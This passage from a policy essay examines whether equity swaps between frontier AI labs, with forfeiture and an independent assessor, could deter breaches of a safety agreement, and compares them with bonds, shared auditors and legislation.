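Without the forfeiture, the stakes would barely discourage cheating. Suppose A secretly trains a forbidden model, which adds $20 billion to the value of its business and takes $20 billion from the value of B's shares. A's stake in B loses $2 billion, so A still gains $18 billion overall. With the forfeiture, A loses its whole $50 billion stake if the assessor finds out, which leaves it $30 billion worse off. A can then expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 37.5 percent.

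The table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller gains, assuming that A's gain always equals B's loss. It leaves out the small feedback from each lab owning part of the other.

| A's gain from cheating | A's net result if nobody finds out | A's net result if the assessor finds out | Chance of detection needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | +$4.5 billion | −$45 billion | 9.1% |
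| $20 billion | +$18 billion | −$30 billion | 37.5% |
| $40 billion | +$36 billion | −$10 billion | 78.3% |
| $100 billion | +$90 billion | +$50 billion | Certain detection is not enough |

The forfeiture makes the stake a hostage in Williamson's sense, because A can lose far more than a tenth of the harm it does to B. But A cannot lose more than the $50 billion stake, so a lab that expected to dominate the market by cheating would still cheat and forfeit the stake.

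The assessor would have to inspect the labs' internal work, since A could use a forbidden model for its own research without selling it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would do much of this inspection. They would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If the penalty were $50 billion, A and B would also have to pay the assessor years in advance and give up the power to dismiss it.

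A single large penalty could still be too severe to use. If A reported an incident two days late, few assessors would take $50 billion from it. A knows this and might ignore the minor rules. The contract would work better if a late report cost A a small fraction of the stake and only a deliberate, serious breach cost it the whole stake.

### How the swap could fail

If the forfeited shares go back to B, B's other shareholders gain $50 billion, which gives B a strong reason to accuse A falsely or trap it in a technical breach. Williamson saw this danger in a bond that the other side wants to keep. The labs could instead send the shares to a charity that neither controls. But if they were Anthropic's Class N shares, they would generally gain votes on the transfer, so the charity could end up with a large block of votes.

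Even then, B might benefit from a false accusation. A finding that cost A $50 billion would reduce the value of B's stake in A by $5 billion, but the scandal might bring B new business worth more than that.

The same $5 billion loss could also encourage collusion. If B discovered a real breach by A, reporting it would reduce the value of B's shares in A. Each lab might overlook the other's breaches, especially if both wanted to release a model that the agreement prohibited. The labs could reward accurate reports, but this would also make false ones more tempting. An assessor with its own access to both labs is a better solution because it does not have to wait for either to complain.

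Near the end of the five-year limit, A could wait a few weeks, sell its shares and then break the agreement. To prevent this, the labs would need to renew the deal well before it expired. They would also have to ban financial contracts that pay out when the other lab's share price falls, since A could use these to protect itself without selling its shares.

An equity swap between two labs does not restrain a third. If labs A and B slow down, lab C can take their customers, and the least cautious developer may take the lead. Adding more labs to the swap soon becomes impractical. If six labs each gave 10 percent of their shares to every other member, rivals would own half of each company. The labs could put shares into a common fund instead, but each would then own less of any particular rival.

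### Equity compared with assessors, contracts and laws

The best argument for equity is that it can work where inspection fails. An assessor may catch lab A training a forbidden model, but might never notice A giving lab B a vague safety warning instead of a useful one. If A owns shares in B, a bad warning costs A a little money whether or not anyone notices. The stake also compensates a lab that keeps its promise and falls behind. If A pauses and the value of B's shares rises by $300 billion, a 10% stake gains A $30 billion, which its directors can point to when shareholders complain. Labs could also negotiate a share swap without waiting for legislation.

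But a cash bond would deter cheating almost as well. Suppose A deposits $50 billion with a third party and loses it if the assessor finds a breach. In the $20 billion example, the chance of detection would have to be at least 40 percent to deter A, compared with 37.5 percent under the share swap. Owning part of B therefore lowers the required chance of detection by only 2.5 percentage points. The rest of the deterrent comes from the threat of forfeiture, which doesn't require rivals to own shares in each other.

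A lab that cheats could instead be required to issue new shares to a charity. This would avoid tying up cash, and the penalty would grow with the lab's value. If cheating raised A's value from $500 billion to $800 billion, a penalty of a tenth of the company would be worth $80 billion instead of $50 billion, which is still too little to deter cheating for a $300 billion gain. But neither the bond nor this penalty would give the two labs a shared interest in high prices or make A less willing to expose B.

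Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a coordinated pause that does not depend on shareholdings. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume only after the danger had been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when to pause.

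Felstead thinks the shared auditor is easier to defend under competition law than a direct agreement between labs, though still risky. A forfeiture clause would probably add to the risk, since a penalty for not complying helps to prove that the companies had an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. A law requiring the labs to stop at a certain point would remove most of this problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

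A law could also cover labs that would never agree to a swap, and it could order them to stop training, whereas a lab facing only a financial penalty can pay and continue. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He wants these rules to add to companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough alone because the incentives are misaligned. OpenAI also argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

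Governments already test models without relying on ownership. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An official tester can compare results from all five companies without passing one lab's secrets to another. A competitor that owns shares in one lab would have to negotiate for the same access.

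Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so an American slowdown would probably need an international agreement. If he is right, neither an American law nor an equity swap between American labs is enough. A swap could include Chinese labs only if both governments let foreign rivals own part of companies they consider strategically vital, and they would probably find it easier to agree on inspections.
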